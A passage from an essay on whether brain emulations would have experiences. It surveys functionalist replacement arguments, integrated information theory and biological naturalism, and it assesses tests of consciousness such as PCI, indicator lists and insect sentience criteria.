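5. If it fades, there is someone in the middle, whom he calls Joe, with only faint experiences. Joe sees tepid pink where the person saw bright red, yet he sincerely insists that the colours are vivid. He is conscious and rational, and he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
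6. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that Robot has experiences after all.

John Searle, a philosopher who rejected functionalism, had imagined a different experience for a patient with only some neurons replaced by chips. The patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's horrified thought has nowhere to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and Searle would hardly want to say that the chips are having the thought.

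Some real patients are as wrong about their own experience as Joe is. People with Anton syndrome have lost their sight but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's. According to Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe's introspection is failing completely, and that it is natural to call this a pathology. Calling Joe healthy because he functions normally assumes that function is all that counts.

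Chalmers's second argument, dancing qualia, is about experiences that differ in kind. Suppose a person sees red where their silicon copy sees blue. If silicon replaces the person's brain a tenth at a time, at least one of the ten steps must make a noticeable difference to the experience. A surgeon could build the silicon version of that tenth, install it beside the original tissue, and add a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience from red to blue or back. But their functional organization would stay the same throughout, so they would never remark on the change or even pause. Chalmers finds it absurd that such a change could escape someone who is paying full attention. He adds that if it could, our own qualia might be dancing all the time, because the molecules in our neurons keep changing while the neurons do the same job.

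Both arguments concern a brain with chips in it, whereas an emulation is a program. Chalmers extends the fading argument by replacing neurons with tiny people, who gradually take over one another's jobs and keep written records of every component's state, until one person does all the work. A processor running an emulation does something very similar when it updates one neuron after another and stores their states in memory. Chalmers later used the same reasoning to argue that a person uploaded gradually would stay conscious throughout.

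Chalmers admits that the dancing argument leaves open whether speed affects the quality of experience, because a surgeon can't swap a circuit for one that runs much faster or slower. This matters for emulations, since the 2024 simulation of a human-sized network ran far slower than a brain. But he thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to matter when nothing else did. He also claims only that Robot would have experiences in the actual world, and accepts that a Robot without them is logically possible.

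### Whether anyone would notice

Both arguments depend on the idea that a rational person would notice a large change in their own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denied this. If the new circuit sends exactly the same signals to the front of the brain as the old one, it isn't absurd to think that introspection would miss a real change.

I find this reply hard to answer because introspection is itself a brain process, and it can only detect changes that affect that process.

 

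Replacing neurons with functionally identical parts would, by design, change nothing that affects a person's ability to notice a change in experience. Everyday cases don't settle whether people would notice one either. Experience fades as people fall asleep, but Chalmers notes that their functioning changes at the same time. Nobody has observed experience or functioning change without the other, so there is no record of how well people notice such a change.

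The argument also needs a reason to believe Joe that doesn't apply to Robot. Robot reports vivid colours too, and anyone who doubts that silicon can be conscious already dismisses that report.

Mogensen tries to avoid both the sudden and the gradual disappearance of experience. If a bronze statue of Aristotle is replaced bit by bit with gold, it eventually becomes unclear whether there is still a bronze on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, if experience is a pattern of activity in a brain, then as chips replace neurons it could become unclear whether the system still counts as a brain, and so whether it still has the original vivid experience. At no point does it clearly have a faint experience, so nobody is clearly conscious and badly mistaken about what they experience.

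Mogensen's reply requires experience to be holistic, meaning that activity in one region produces experience only as part of the whole pattern. Otherwise a surgeon could replace just the visual neurons and create a patient who is blind and denies it. Mogensen calls his assumptions plausible but controversial, and many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that consciousness can have borderline cases. The reply shows that someone can consistently deny experience to silicon without accepting that a case like Joe's is possible, but it doesn't show that silicon lacks experience.

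### Which functions have to match

Functionalists also disagree about how much of a system's inner working has to match. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, illustrate this with a tiny machine that has two internal variables, $x$ and $y$, and an input $u$:

$$x_{t+1} = y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t \oplus u_t$$

The operation $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The machine's output is $x$. If both variables start at 0, a single pulse of input makes the output alternate between 0 and 1 from then on.

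Someone could build this machine as two memory cells that it keeps rewriting, as a long one-way circuit with separate parts for each moment, or as a table that lists the right output for every possible history of inputs. Over any fixed stretch of time, all three give identical outputs. But if an experimenter holds $y$ at 0, the first machine stops alternating. In the one-way circuit, the experimenter would have to hold a whole row of parts, and the table contains no $y$ to hold.

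Kanai and Ma think functionalists can conclude that a system shares the brain's experience only if it matches the brain's responses to internal interventions as well as its behaviour. On this version of functionalism, perturbation tests are evidence about experience, and a conversation alone is very weak evidence. They also require the system's states to be real divisions in the machine itself, not labels applied by an observer. They leave open whether an ordinary computer running an emulation meets this condition.

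Real emulations will match only approximately, so Kanai and Ma add a second result. If the emulation's organization differs from the brain's by less than $\varepsilon$, and experience changes smoothly with organization, then the difference in experience is less than

$$L\,\varepsilon$$

where $L$ is the most that experience can change per unit of change in organization. They acknowledge that the result follows immediately from the assumption. Nobody knows $L$, or how to measure a difference in experience, so even a convinced functionalist can't yet say whether making every synapse 2 percent too strong would matter.

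### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. It identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects inside a physical system. The amount of experience, written Φ (phi), reflects how much of that structure would disappear if the system were cut at its weakest point.

Two switches give a simplified picture of integration. If switches A and B copy each other, anyone who knows their present state can predict the next one. Replacing the signal from B to A with coin flips makes A unpredictable, which loses one bit. Replacing the signal from A to B also loses one bit, so the two switches are integrated. If B copies A but A responds only to the outside world, they are not integrated, because B sends no signal to A and cutting that direction loses nothing. The real calculation covers every combination of parts, as well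 as past and future states, so nobody can carry it out for a brain.

The theory also has an exclusion rule. When sets of parts overlap, only the set with the highest Φ has an experience. This is why, on the theory, two people talking to each other don't form a third mind.

In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, Tononi and Koch (2015) applied this to machines. A network in which signals flow only forward has zero Φ, like the chain, but for a limited number of time steps it can reproduce the inputs and outputs of any network with loops. It could therefore pass for a person without having any experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives a small example with three networks that each count eight coins before opening a tollgate. They pass through the same overall sequence of states, but their cause-effect structures differ.

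An emulation reproduces the brain's internal interactions too, but Tononi and Koch still deny that it would have the brain's experience. They think consciousness is a physical property, like gravity, and a computer simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time around itself. In their view, experience depends on the causal power of the hardware. Each transistor connects to only a few others, so they suspect that the computer would break up into many tiny systems with very low Φ. The theory allows even a very simple circuit a trace of experience, so each fragment might have a little, but none would have the person's. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), this holds whatever software the computer runs.

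Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied integrated information theory to a small system of on-off units and to a basic computer, also made of such units, that simulated it perfectly. The two were functionally equivalent, but according to the theory they were not equivalent in experience, whichever function the small system performed. The researchers conclude that a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons, without reproducing the experience. This is a strong demonstration of what the theory implies, but it is not evidence that the theory is true, because the researchers calculated the difference in experience from the theory and did not observe it.

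The direct evidence comes from experiments on people, cited by Tononi and Koch, in which a magnetic pulse to the brain sets off a complex response when they are awake and a simpler or more local one in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Their theory predicts this, but a functionalist might too, since the brain also works differently in those states. The results therefore probably don't favour either view by much.

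Critics also raise the unfolding argument, which starts from the one-way networks. If a network with loops and its one-way equivalent give the same answers to every question, no experiment that relies on people's reports can confirm that only the first is conscious. Tononi and Koch's approach is to test the theory first on healthy humans, whose reports are the most trustworthy, and then extrapolate. Another objection is that the theory makes consciousness too easy to achieve. Schwitzgebel writes in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that, on this theory, engineers could easily design systems with arbitrarily high degrees of consciousness.

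Kanai and Ma argue that treating transistors as a computer's units is already an outside observer's choice, and that some combination of transistors might better capture the machine's own organization. They also point out that the verdict depends on the exclusion rule. Without that rule, a computer could have an experience at the level of the emulated neurons, whatever its transistors were doing.

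Shanahan, in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), used the gradual replacement argument against integrated information theory. The theory's defenders have a better answer than most, because they already accept sudden changes in experience. Tononi and Koch predict that if someone slowly weakened the fibres joining the brain's two halves, one mind would abruptly become two. Suppose that each half has a Φ of 100 while the whole brain's Φ falls from 101 to 99. Φ changes smoothly, but the halves now have a higher value than the whole. Under the theory's exclusion rule, only the set with the highest Φ among overlapping sets of parts is conscious, so the single mind is replaced by two. Experience could disappear in the same way during neuron replacement, without the brute jump in the laws of nature that Chalmers objected to, but this answer depends on the exclusion rule being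 right.

### Living brains and simulated storms

In 1980 Searle pointed out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to get them wet, and asked why a simulated mind should be any different. The comparison gives little reason to accept his view, because it works only if consciousness is like wetness, which depends on what water does to other matter. If consciousness is like arithmetic, the comparison fails, because a computer that simulates an adding machine really does add.

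Biological naturalists try to identify what the simulation lacks. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that consciousness is tied to life. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes this as the claim that consciousness needs an organic, living substrate. Possible requirements include metabolism, cell membranes, and the way organisms maintain themselves. A living cell must keep rebuilding itself to survive, whereas a memory chip persists even when it does nothing. Kanai and Ma respond that defenders of this view must explain what living material contributes and why nothing else could do the same. That demand is fair, but functionalists haven't shown that organization alone is enough either.

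Mogensen notes a different doubt, associated with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who connects minds with metabolism: perhaps only neurons, glia and similar cells could have a brain's fine-grained functional organization. Chalmers's principle would then be true but would never apply to a silicon brain. Unlike the claim that experience needs living matter, this doubt is partly testable. If metabolism shapes how neurons respond, an emulation without it should eventually fail a perturbation test. A modeller could then add metabolism to the software, but someone like Seth would answer that simulating metabolism doesn't keep anything alive.

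Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, distinguishes simulating from duplicating more precisely, using three models of a forest fire. A laptop can simulate the fire by storing a number for each tree. Students can act it out with candles on a chessboard, lighting and removing them by hand according to the rules. Or they can stand matches close together, light one, and let the fire spread. Only the matches duplicate the fire, because they have the relevant physical property, which is that they burn, and they change through the relevant process, which is heat spreading from one to the next. The candles also burn, but the students light each one by hand.

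Brinz then applies this to a published brain model with a million spiking neurons and half a billion synapses. A duplicate of the brain, relative to that model, would have to meet at least six criteria:

1. It contains vast numbers of parts with the electrical properties of neurons, and others with the properties of synapses.
2. The neuron-like parts fire spikes.
3. Their activity depends on the movement of ions, which are charged particles.
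4. Dopamine and enzymes act on the synapse-like parts.
5. The synapse-like parts change strength over both short and long periods.
6. All these parts connect to one another in the right way.

An emulation on an ordinary computer fails, however accurate it is. Its memory holds numbers that stand for the neurons' voltages, but the voltages in the hardware don't rise and fall with those numbers. In the usual 32-bit format, the number 1 has seven bits set to one and the number 2 has only one, so doubling a neuron's activity can mean fewer charged memory cells. The memory cells for two connected neurons are also in no closer physical contact than those for two unconnected neurons.

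Brinz accepts that the criteria depend on the chosen model. An artificial heart made of metal and ceramics duplicates a heart as a pump, while one printed from human cells may duplicate its anatomy but be unable to pump. A transplanted heart has to pump, but nobody knows which model of the brain matters for experience, so failing the six criteria doesn't show that an emulation feels nothing. Brinz also allows that many mental abilities may need only the brain's computations.

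### What neuromorphic hardware would change

Neuromorphic chips have physical parts that act like neurons and synapses. Some use memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, so a stronger connection in the model is physically stronger in the chip. Brinz thinks analog chips of this kind could duplicate the brain's computations, at least relative to simple models. In the table, an emulation runs either on an ordinary computer or on a chip that physically copies the brain's connections and dynamics.

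| View | Ordinary computer | Neuromorphic copy |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism, with organization at the level of neurons | The original's experience | The original's experience |
| Functionalism that also requires real internal states in the machine | Open | More likely to qualify |
| Integrated information theory | Almost none | Possibly much like the original's |
| Biological naturalism | None | None, unless the hardware is in some sense alive |

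Hardware matters most under integrated information theory. According to *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the theory, Tononi and Koch hold that an electronic device with connectivity and dynamics like the brain's would be conscious, while an equally capable emulation on a conventional computer would not. A neuromorphic chip wouldn't necessarily qualify, because some are standard digital hardware built for parallel processing, and under the theory the answer depends on how a chip's transistors affect one another.

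Brinz reports that different devices, taken together, already meet nearly all of the six criteria. One uses ion gradients, and another, made of organic material, responds to dopamine from living cells. No single machine comes close to meeting all six. The largest system Brinz mentions would have up to 10 million artificial neurons, far fewer than a human brain has.

### Why better matching doesn't settle it

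Someone could move an emulation from an ordinary computer to a neuromorphic one without changing anything it does or reports. According to integrated information theory, the move might create a mind. Functionalists would say the mind had been there all along, and biological naturalists would say there still wasn't one. All three views predict the same recordings, behaviour and answers to questions, so this evidence can't favour one view over another.

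Greater accuracy can still make experience more probable, but only up to a limit. The overall probability is an average over the views, weighted by how much credence a person gives each:

$$P(\text{experience}) = \sum_i P(\text{view}_i)\; P(\text{experience} \mid \text{view}_i, \text{data})$$

Someone might give functionalism a probability of 50 percent, integrated information theory 20 percent and biological naturalism 30 percent, and treat the last two as ruling out experience on an ordinary computer. If tests make this person 90 percent sure that the emulation has the right organization, the probability of experience is 45 percent. Even a perfect match on tests of function could raise it only to 50 percent. Failed tests could lower it toward zero, because functionalism would no longer support experience either.

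Evidence that changes how much weight each theory gets has to come from somewhere else, most obviously from human brains. Tononi and Koch's distinctive prediction is that a silent neuron contributes to experience if it could have fired, but not if a drug or a beam of light prevents it from firing. However, if the neuron would have stayed silent anyway, blocking it changes nothing else in the brain, including the processes that produce the person's report, so the person would describe the same experience whether or not the theory is right.

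## Tests for experience in an emulation

An emulation of a person would probably tell anyone who asked that it was conscious. Researchers have also proposed less direct tests, some for brain-injured patients who can't speak and some for computers. All of these tests are hard to interpret when applied to an emulation, because a good one does whatever the brain did, including whatever the test measures. In *From Structure to Self* (2025), Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation points out that the criteria for a successful emulation depend heavily on assumptions about the philosophy of mind.

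### Asking the emulation

Suppose that an emulation is a functionally exact copy of someone who, when asked, says that of course she has experiences. Everything between hearing the question and speaking the answer happens in the copy as it did in her, so the copy gives the same answer. It would do so whether or not it felt anything:

$$\frac{P(\text{says it is conscious} \mid \text{exact copy, experience})}{P(\text{says it is conscious} \mid \text{exact copy, no experience})} = 1$$

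A more detailed answer from the copy about its experience isn't better evidence that it has any. The copy might describe the smell of coffee beautifully, or get angry that anyone doubted it, but the original person would have done the same.

A person's report of experience is better evidence than an emulation's because hardly anyone doubts that a healthy, awake adult is conscious. A person's report can therefore help show whether they were dreaming or in dreamless sleep. An emulation's report can help in the same way only if there is already some reason to think the emulation can have experiences.

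The ratio is exactly 1 only if the tester knows that the copy is accurate. Otherwise, a normal answer is some evidence of accuracy, which matters to a functionalist. Suppose a tester thinks the emulation has a 50 percent chance of being accurate and, if accurate, a 50 percent chance of having experiences. The tester assumes that an inaccurate emulation has none. If accurate emulations give a normal answer 95 percent of the time and inaccurate ones 50 percent of the time, a normal answer raises the chance of accuracy to about 66 percent and the chance of experience from 25 to 33 percent. The chance of experience still can't exceed 50 percent, because of the tester's doubt about functionalism.

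The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner designed a stricter interview, the AI Consciousness Test. Testers keep a machine off the internet, and its developers keep it from learning much about consciousness or neuroscience. The testers then ask it about ideas such as swapping bodies or surviving the deletion of its program. If it grasps these ideas easily, its own experience is supposed to explain why. An emulated adult can't take this test, because the scan copies what the original person learned about minds from decades of hearing other people talk about them.

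Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the interview wouldn't settle whether an isolated machine has experiences either. Its answers will always have some mechanical explanation, and anyone who already doubted that such a mechanism could have experiences has no reason to stop doubting when it answers well.

An emulated person's reports are much more useful when they reveal a problem. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that synapses missed during reconstruction could show up as amnesia. A coarse simulation time step can also make neurons fire together artificially. The person might notice such a fault, for instance as a gap in vision, before any engineer did. Linssen and Koene suggest testing soon after the emulation starts, because becoming an upload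 could itself change someone's personality and goals and confuse later comparisons.

Testers should compare what the emulation says about its vision with how well it detects flashes of light.

| | Detects the flashes | Misses the flashes |
|---|---|---|
| Says it can see | As expected if the original had normal sight | Resembles Anton syndrome |
| Says it can't see | Resembles blindsight, in which people with damage to visual cortex guess correctly about things they say they don't see | Resembles ordinary blindness |

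In every cell but the first, the emulation has a functional fault that the original lacked, and its builders can look for the cause. A functionalist would conclude that the emulation's experience probably differs from the original's too. Someone who thinks software can't feel anything would agree about the fault but draw no conclusion from it about experience.

### Schneider's chip test

Schneider also proposed testing the hardware inside a person. In a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, Schneider (2016) imagines a patient who stays awake while surgeons replace part of the brain that supports some aspect of consciousness with a microchip. If the patient loses part of the visual field, for example, the chip may be made of the wrong material. Engineers should then try to build a better one, and if they fail for years, perhaps that material can't support consciousness. If the patient notices no loss,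 the material is suitable in principle, although a machine made from it would still need the right organization.

Schneider insists that the test chip be of the same kind and design as the hardware in question. For an emulation, that probably means connecting the patient's brain to a program on the processors that will run the emulation. The program would also have to run at the brain's speed.

In Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection, the patient is $r_0$ before the surgery and $r_n$ once chips have replaced the whole brain. Schneider wants a test because she doesn't trust $r_n$ when it says that it is still conscious. But $r_{n-1}$ has only one more piece of living tissue than $r_n$, and $r_{n-2}$ only two. Anyone who distrusts $r_n$ needs a reason to trust the earlier reports, and Schneider doesn't give one. Replacing the brain gradually doesn't help, because people can slide into a mistake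 by small steps.

Their illustration builds on Schwitzgebel's point against Chalmers that introspection can miss a change if it receives the same signals as before. Surgeons silence region B, which normally produces the feeling of thirst, and install a chip in its place. When the part of the brain that handles introspection queries region B, the chip returns the usual signal, and the patient sincerely concludes that she is still thirsty.

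Schneider had considered chips that fool their users, which she calls "sham qualia" chips. She argues that building one would take a deliberate and expensive effort, so people would know about it. But the designers of the chip in region B only wanted it to replace the tissue properly. Schwitzgebel also doubted, in his blog reply, that a sham chip would be harder to make than a genuine one.

The test therefore has what Udell and Schwitzgebel call an audience problem. A pass shouldn't convince anyone who doubts that silicon can be conscious, and people who already think it can don't need the test. I think this makes it fail as a test of experience. A report of loss isn't decisive either, since the surgeons may have connected a good chip badly.

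It would still be very informative if patient after patient reported a loss even though the chip matched every signal engineers could measure in the old tissue and they had ruled out faulty connections. The brain produces these reports, so the chip must have affected the remaining neurons differently from the old tissue in some way that nobody had measured. An emulation built from the same measurements would miss that difference too.

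Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest a similar use for the test, as a check on function. A replacement brain might produce the right behaviour with a mostly one-way circuit where the original had loops. Replacing the brain piece by piece might expose the difference, because each new part has to work with living tissue that is still adapted to the old signals. The difference would matter to someone who thinks that experience depends on organization at that scale.

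### A score from a magnetic pulse

Doctors already face a version of this problem with patients who survive severe brain injury but don't respond to anyone. Casali and colleagues introduced a promising measure for these patients, the perturbational complexity index (PCI), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (2013). PCI doesn't require the patient to understand or do anything.

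To measure it, researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the brain's electrical response through electrodes on the scalp. They estimate where in the cortex the activity arose, and make a table with a row for each location and a column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds. Each cell holds a 1 if the pulse caused significant activity there and then, and a 0 otherwise. Finally, they measure how far a compression algorithm can shrink the table:

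$$\text{PCI} = \frac{c \,\log_2 L}{L\,H}, \qquad H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $L$ is the number of cells, $c$ is the number of distinct patterns the algorithm finds as it reads through the table, and $p$ is the share of cells that hold a 1. Dividing by $H$ stops a table from scoring low just because it contains few 1s. A large table filled at random scores about 1, and one that repeats the same pattern scores close to 0.

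The index is high only when the pulse reaches many areas and they respond in different ways. In one volunteer, it was 0.51 when the person was awake. During deep sleep, the same pulse caused a brief local response that scored 0.21. A stronger pulse set off activity across much of the cortex, but the areas all responded in much the same way, so the score was only 0.23. Across 32 healthy people, Casali and colleagues found values between 0.44 and 0.67 during wakefulness, and between 0.12 and 0.31 in deep sleep or under anaesthesia.

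Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, then looked for a cut-off using 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could say whether they had been conscious during the measurement. A single threshold separated the conscious from the unconscious measurements without error. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, give the published value as 0.31, with higher scores counted as conscious. People who were dreaming or had received the anaesthetic ketamine scored above the threshold, although they were cut off from their surroundings.

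The threshold also works fairly well in patients. Casarotto and colleagues found that it picked out 94.7 percent of those in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness. Nine of 43 patients who had shown no such signs also scored above it, and may have been conscious without being able to show it. When Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated the test in Moscow, 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above 0.31, as did four of 11 unresponsive patients. The team followed three of those four for six months, and one began to show signs of awareness.

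A high score is good evidence of experience in a human patient, but an emulation would get one for a different reason. A tester would apply a simulated pulse, calculate what scalp electrodes would have recorded, and compress the resulting table. If the emulated neurons respond as the living ones did, the table and the score will be the same as the living brain's. This wouldn't help settle whether software can feel anything, because people on both sides of that question already expect this result.

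Much cruder models already reproduce the pattern. In *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) simulated a human brain as 68 regions, using a few equations for the average activity of each. Over 60 runs of each condition, the model scored higher with settings that imitated wakefulness than with settings that imitated deep sleep or anaesthesia. The researchers were modelling anaesthetic drugs and did not claim that the program was ever awake.

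*Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* (2025) simulated pulses in models of the brains of healthy people and patients. Average scores were 130 for the healthy group, 122 for the minimally conscious group and 116 for the unresponsive group, though the groups overlapped a lot. This version of the index uses a different scale, so the 0.31 cut-off doesn't apply. The cut-off can be used for an emulation only if its score is calculated the same way the clinical researchers calculated theirs.

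Another reason for caution is that, according to integrated information theory, which originally inspired the index, consciousness depends on the physical hardware. Under that theory, a pulse applied to simulated neurons tests the wrong network.

The index is still a good check on whether an emulated brain is working. Testers could measure it in the living person, awake and asleep, before the scan. If she scored 0.55 awake and 0.24 in deep sleep, and her emulation scored 0.24 when it was supposed to be awake, its builders would know that something was badly wrong, whether or not they thought software could have experiences.

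### Lists of indicators

Other researchers start from theories of consciousness and work out what features each one requires. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, 2023) does this for AI and lists 14 "indicator properties". Several come from global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when a limited-capacity system broadcasts it to many specialised parts of the brain. Others include signals that loop back through the stages of perception, a way of telling reliable perceptions from noise, and a model of the system's own attention. Assessors inspect how a system works, and the more indicators they find, the better a candidate for consciousness they consider it.

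Imitation is less likely to mislead an assessor who uses the list of indicators than one who relies on an interview. A language model trained on someone's diary might talk about its feelings as convincingly as an emulation of the writer, but an assessor could examine the two programs and find that they have different indicators. An emulation is also easier to inspect than a living brain. To test for a global workspace, an assessor could silence the simulated neurons thought to broadcast information and see whether it stops reaching the rest of the network.

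The 2023 list rests on the working hypothesis that the right computations are enough for consciousness. An accurate emulation would have every indicator that a human brain has, so finding them would show someone who rejects that hypothesis only that the copy was accurate. In a follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Butlin, Long and colleagues present indicators as a way to adjust how likely consciousness seems, not as proof. Such a list is most useful for testing an incomplete emulation. For example, if a model lacked the loops that one theory requires, that theory would not support the claim that the model had experiences.

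Theories of consciousness are hard to extend in practice from people to other systems, a difficulty that Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) call the generalization problem in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*. Global workspace theory describes in detail how the workspace operates in people, but it doesn't yet specify what would count as a workspace in an arbitrary system. Researchers take at least 22 theories seriously, and Bayne and colleagues expect these theories to conflict more over systems that are less like us.

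### Extending tests from humans to other systems

Bayne and colleagues propose judging any test of consciousness on four dimensions. The target population is the set of systems the test is meant for. Specificity is how rarely the test passes systems that aren't conscious, and sensitivity is how rarely it fails systems that are. Rational confidence is how well the evidence supports the estimates of specificity and sensitivity. Specificity depends on the population. For example, following a spoken command is good evidence of consciousness in a brain-injured patient but very poor evidence in a computer program.

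Nobody can measure a test's specificity directly, since there is no independent way to check which systems are conscious. Bayne and colleagues discuss three ways around this. The first two are to argue that a new test is a variant of an accepted one, or that a good theory supports it. The third, which they favour, treats consciousness as a natural kind, a category with a shared underlying nature, as heat turned out to be. People first judged temperature by touch, then built thermometers that roughly agreed with touch, and later came to trust the thermometers more.

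Researchers begin testing for consciousness in healthy adults, who can report their experiences. They keep the tests that agree with one another in these adults and apply them to a similar group, such as infants or unresponsive patients, along with new tests suited to that group. They use the results to revise their confidence in every test, including its use in healthy adults, and then repeat the process with less similar groups, reaching artificial systems much later.

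It isn't obvious where an emulated person belongs in this order. Bayne and colleagues say that researchers could measure a group's distance from healthy adults by its mental abilities, its architecture, its physiology or its evolutionary relationship to us. A good emulation is closer to a healthy adult than a newborn baby is in mental abilities, but further away than a worm in physiology. To choose between these measures, researchers would have to decide what experience depends on, which the tests were supposed to help them find out.

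Agreement between tests is also weaker evidence in an emulation. Bayne and colleagues want several independent tests because different tests are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. But an accurate emulation passes the interview, the magnetic-pulse test and the indicator list all because it reproduces the brain's function. If function isn't enough for experience, all three tests wrongly indicate experience. A tester who counted them as independent evidence would be far too confident.

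Human patients can also provide a later check on PCI. If an unresponsive patient with a high PCI recovers and describes what she heard in the ward, her doctors learn that the index was right. An emulation's later testimony can't provide this check, because it would be another report from the system whose experience is in question.

### Insects and worms

Brown, Paul and Birch (2024), in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, object to testing unresponsive humans first and most animals later. They point out that researchers already have many animal tests and can run them on many species. They sort these tests into five groups: certain kinds of learning, decisions that weigh feelings against other information, signs of imagining or planning, signs that an animal monitors its own knowledge, and sleep that resembles human dreaming sleep. They also ask whether clinical measures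 such as PCI track experience itself or only states like wakefulness and coma, which could in principle occur without experience.

Flies do surprisingly well on some of these tests. In 2015, researchers at the California Institute of Technology repeatedly passed a shadow over feeding fruit flies, which drove them from their food. The flies took longer to settle down after more shadows, as if the threat had put them in a lasting state of alarm. In a 2022 review, *Can insects feel pain?*, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues applied eight criteria, including pain-sensing nerves connected to the parts of the brain that combine information, and behaviour that protects a wound. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six of them. Gibbons and colleagues also let bumblebees choose between feeders, some of which were unpleasantly hot. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the others were equally sweet, but used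 them when they were sweeter, so their response to heat was more than a fixed reflex.

Andrew Barron and Colin Klein made a more general argument in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). They hold that the most basic kind of experience in vertebrates depends on the midbrain, which combines information about the body and its surroundings into a single model that guides movement. Because parts of the insect brain do a similar job, they conclude that insects probably have experience too. The argument depends on the claim about the midbrain, and many neuroscientists think that experience needs the cortex.

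*Do insects feel pain?* (1984), by Craig Eisemann and colleagues, describes evidence against insect pain. Insects keep walking on a crushed foot without easing the pressure on it, and a locust kept feeding while a mantis ate it. These cases count against pain like ours, but much less against experience in general, since an insect might see colours without feeling injuries. The tests that flies and bees pass also have a weakness, because a few lines of code could weigh heat against sugar, or store a level of alarm that fades with time, and hardly anyone would think the program felt anything.

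The evidence for experience in worms is weaker. *C. elegans* pulls back from harmful heat and learns to avoid odours linked to bacteria that made it ill, but Barron and Klein think it responds mostly to its immediate surroundings and lacks a central model of the kind they describe. Having few neurons doesn't rule out experience, because nobody knows how many it requires. I think flies are much more likely than worms to have experiences, but I'm not confident about either.

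An emulated fly could inherit all of this evidence. If the builders copied the circuits behind the alarm state, the virtual fly would also flee from shadows and take time to calm down. The chance that it has experiences then depends on two separate uncertainties. Assuming that an emulated fly has none if living flies have none,

$$P(\text{emulated fly}) = P(\text{living flies}) \times P(\text{emulation preserves it} \mid \text{living flies})$$

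Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that living flies have experience, and a 50 percent chance that emulation preserves it, should give the emulated fly a 15 percent chance of experience. A more accurate emulation would not change the 30 percent. The chance that a living person has experience is close to 100 percent, so a fly is a poor subject for testing whether emulation preserves experience, though it is convenient for testing almost everything else.

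Fly emulations so far reproduce few of the markers of experience found in living flies. Eon's fly has no hunger, lasting alarm or learning, so behavioural evidence from living flies hardly bears on Andregg's statement that the emulation is conscious in a limited sense. Modellers can also add markers by hand. Asis's fly model learned to avoid an odour, a kind of learning that appears on lists of pain criteria, but Asis had to supply the punishment signal directly.

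Small animals can contribute more to the tests themselves. Bayne's group and Brown's group both want to know which markers go together and why. In a good fly emulation, researchers could silence one set of neurons after another and see whether the lasting alarm, the dream-like sleep and the more demanding kinds of learning disappear together. If they did, and experiments on living flies confirmed it, that would suggest a single underlying mechanism to look for in other species. Rats are a useful step between flies and people. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics* (2021) reports that a version of PCI, measured with electrical pulses inside the brain, drops sharply when rats go under anaesthesia, as it does in humans.

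### Any experience, or the same kind

An emulation might have experiences quite unlike the original's. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 6b requires the same kind of experience, so showing that an emulation felt something would fall well short of showing that it had reached that level. Most of the tests above address only whether an emulation has any experience at all. Bayne and colleagues distinguish tests for being conscious in general from tests for particular contents, such as pain. PCI is a test of the first kind, so a person in agony and a person enjoying a concert could have the same score.

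A tester could compare kinds of experience using judgments of similarity. Before the scan, the person rates how alike pairs of colours look. Twenty colours make 190 pairs, and she should rate them all twice to show how consistent she is. The emulation then rates the same pairs. If it finds orange closer to blue than to red, and she didn't, its colour vision has changed. If the ratings match, the relations between its colours are intact, but the colours themselves could still differ, because the ratings wouldn't reveal a swap of two colours that left all the similarities unchanged.

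If a tester accepts that an emulation is conscious, its reports can help show whether its experience has changed. Suppose it says that music has sounded flat and unpleasant since the scan. That is evidence of a change, just as it would be from a patient after brain surgery, and the builders should look for a fault in how the model handles sound or reward. A complaint of constant pain deserves attention even from a tester who hasn't accepted that the emulation is conscious, since it might be suffering.

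The method can detect only changes in experience that also change function. If the emulation were functionally exact but running in software gave every sound a different quality, as in Chalmers's case of someone who sees blue instead of red, the emulation would still praise the same music in the same words.

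## Whether the emulation is the same person

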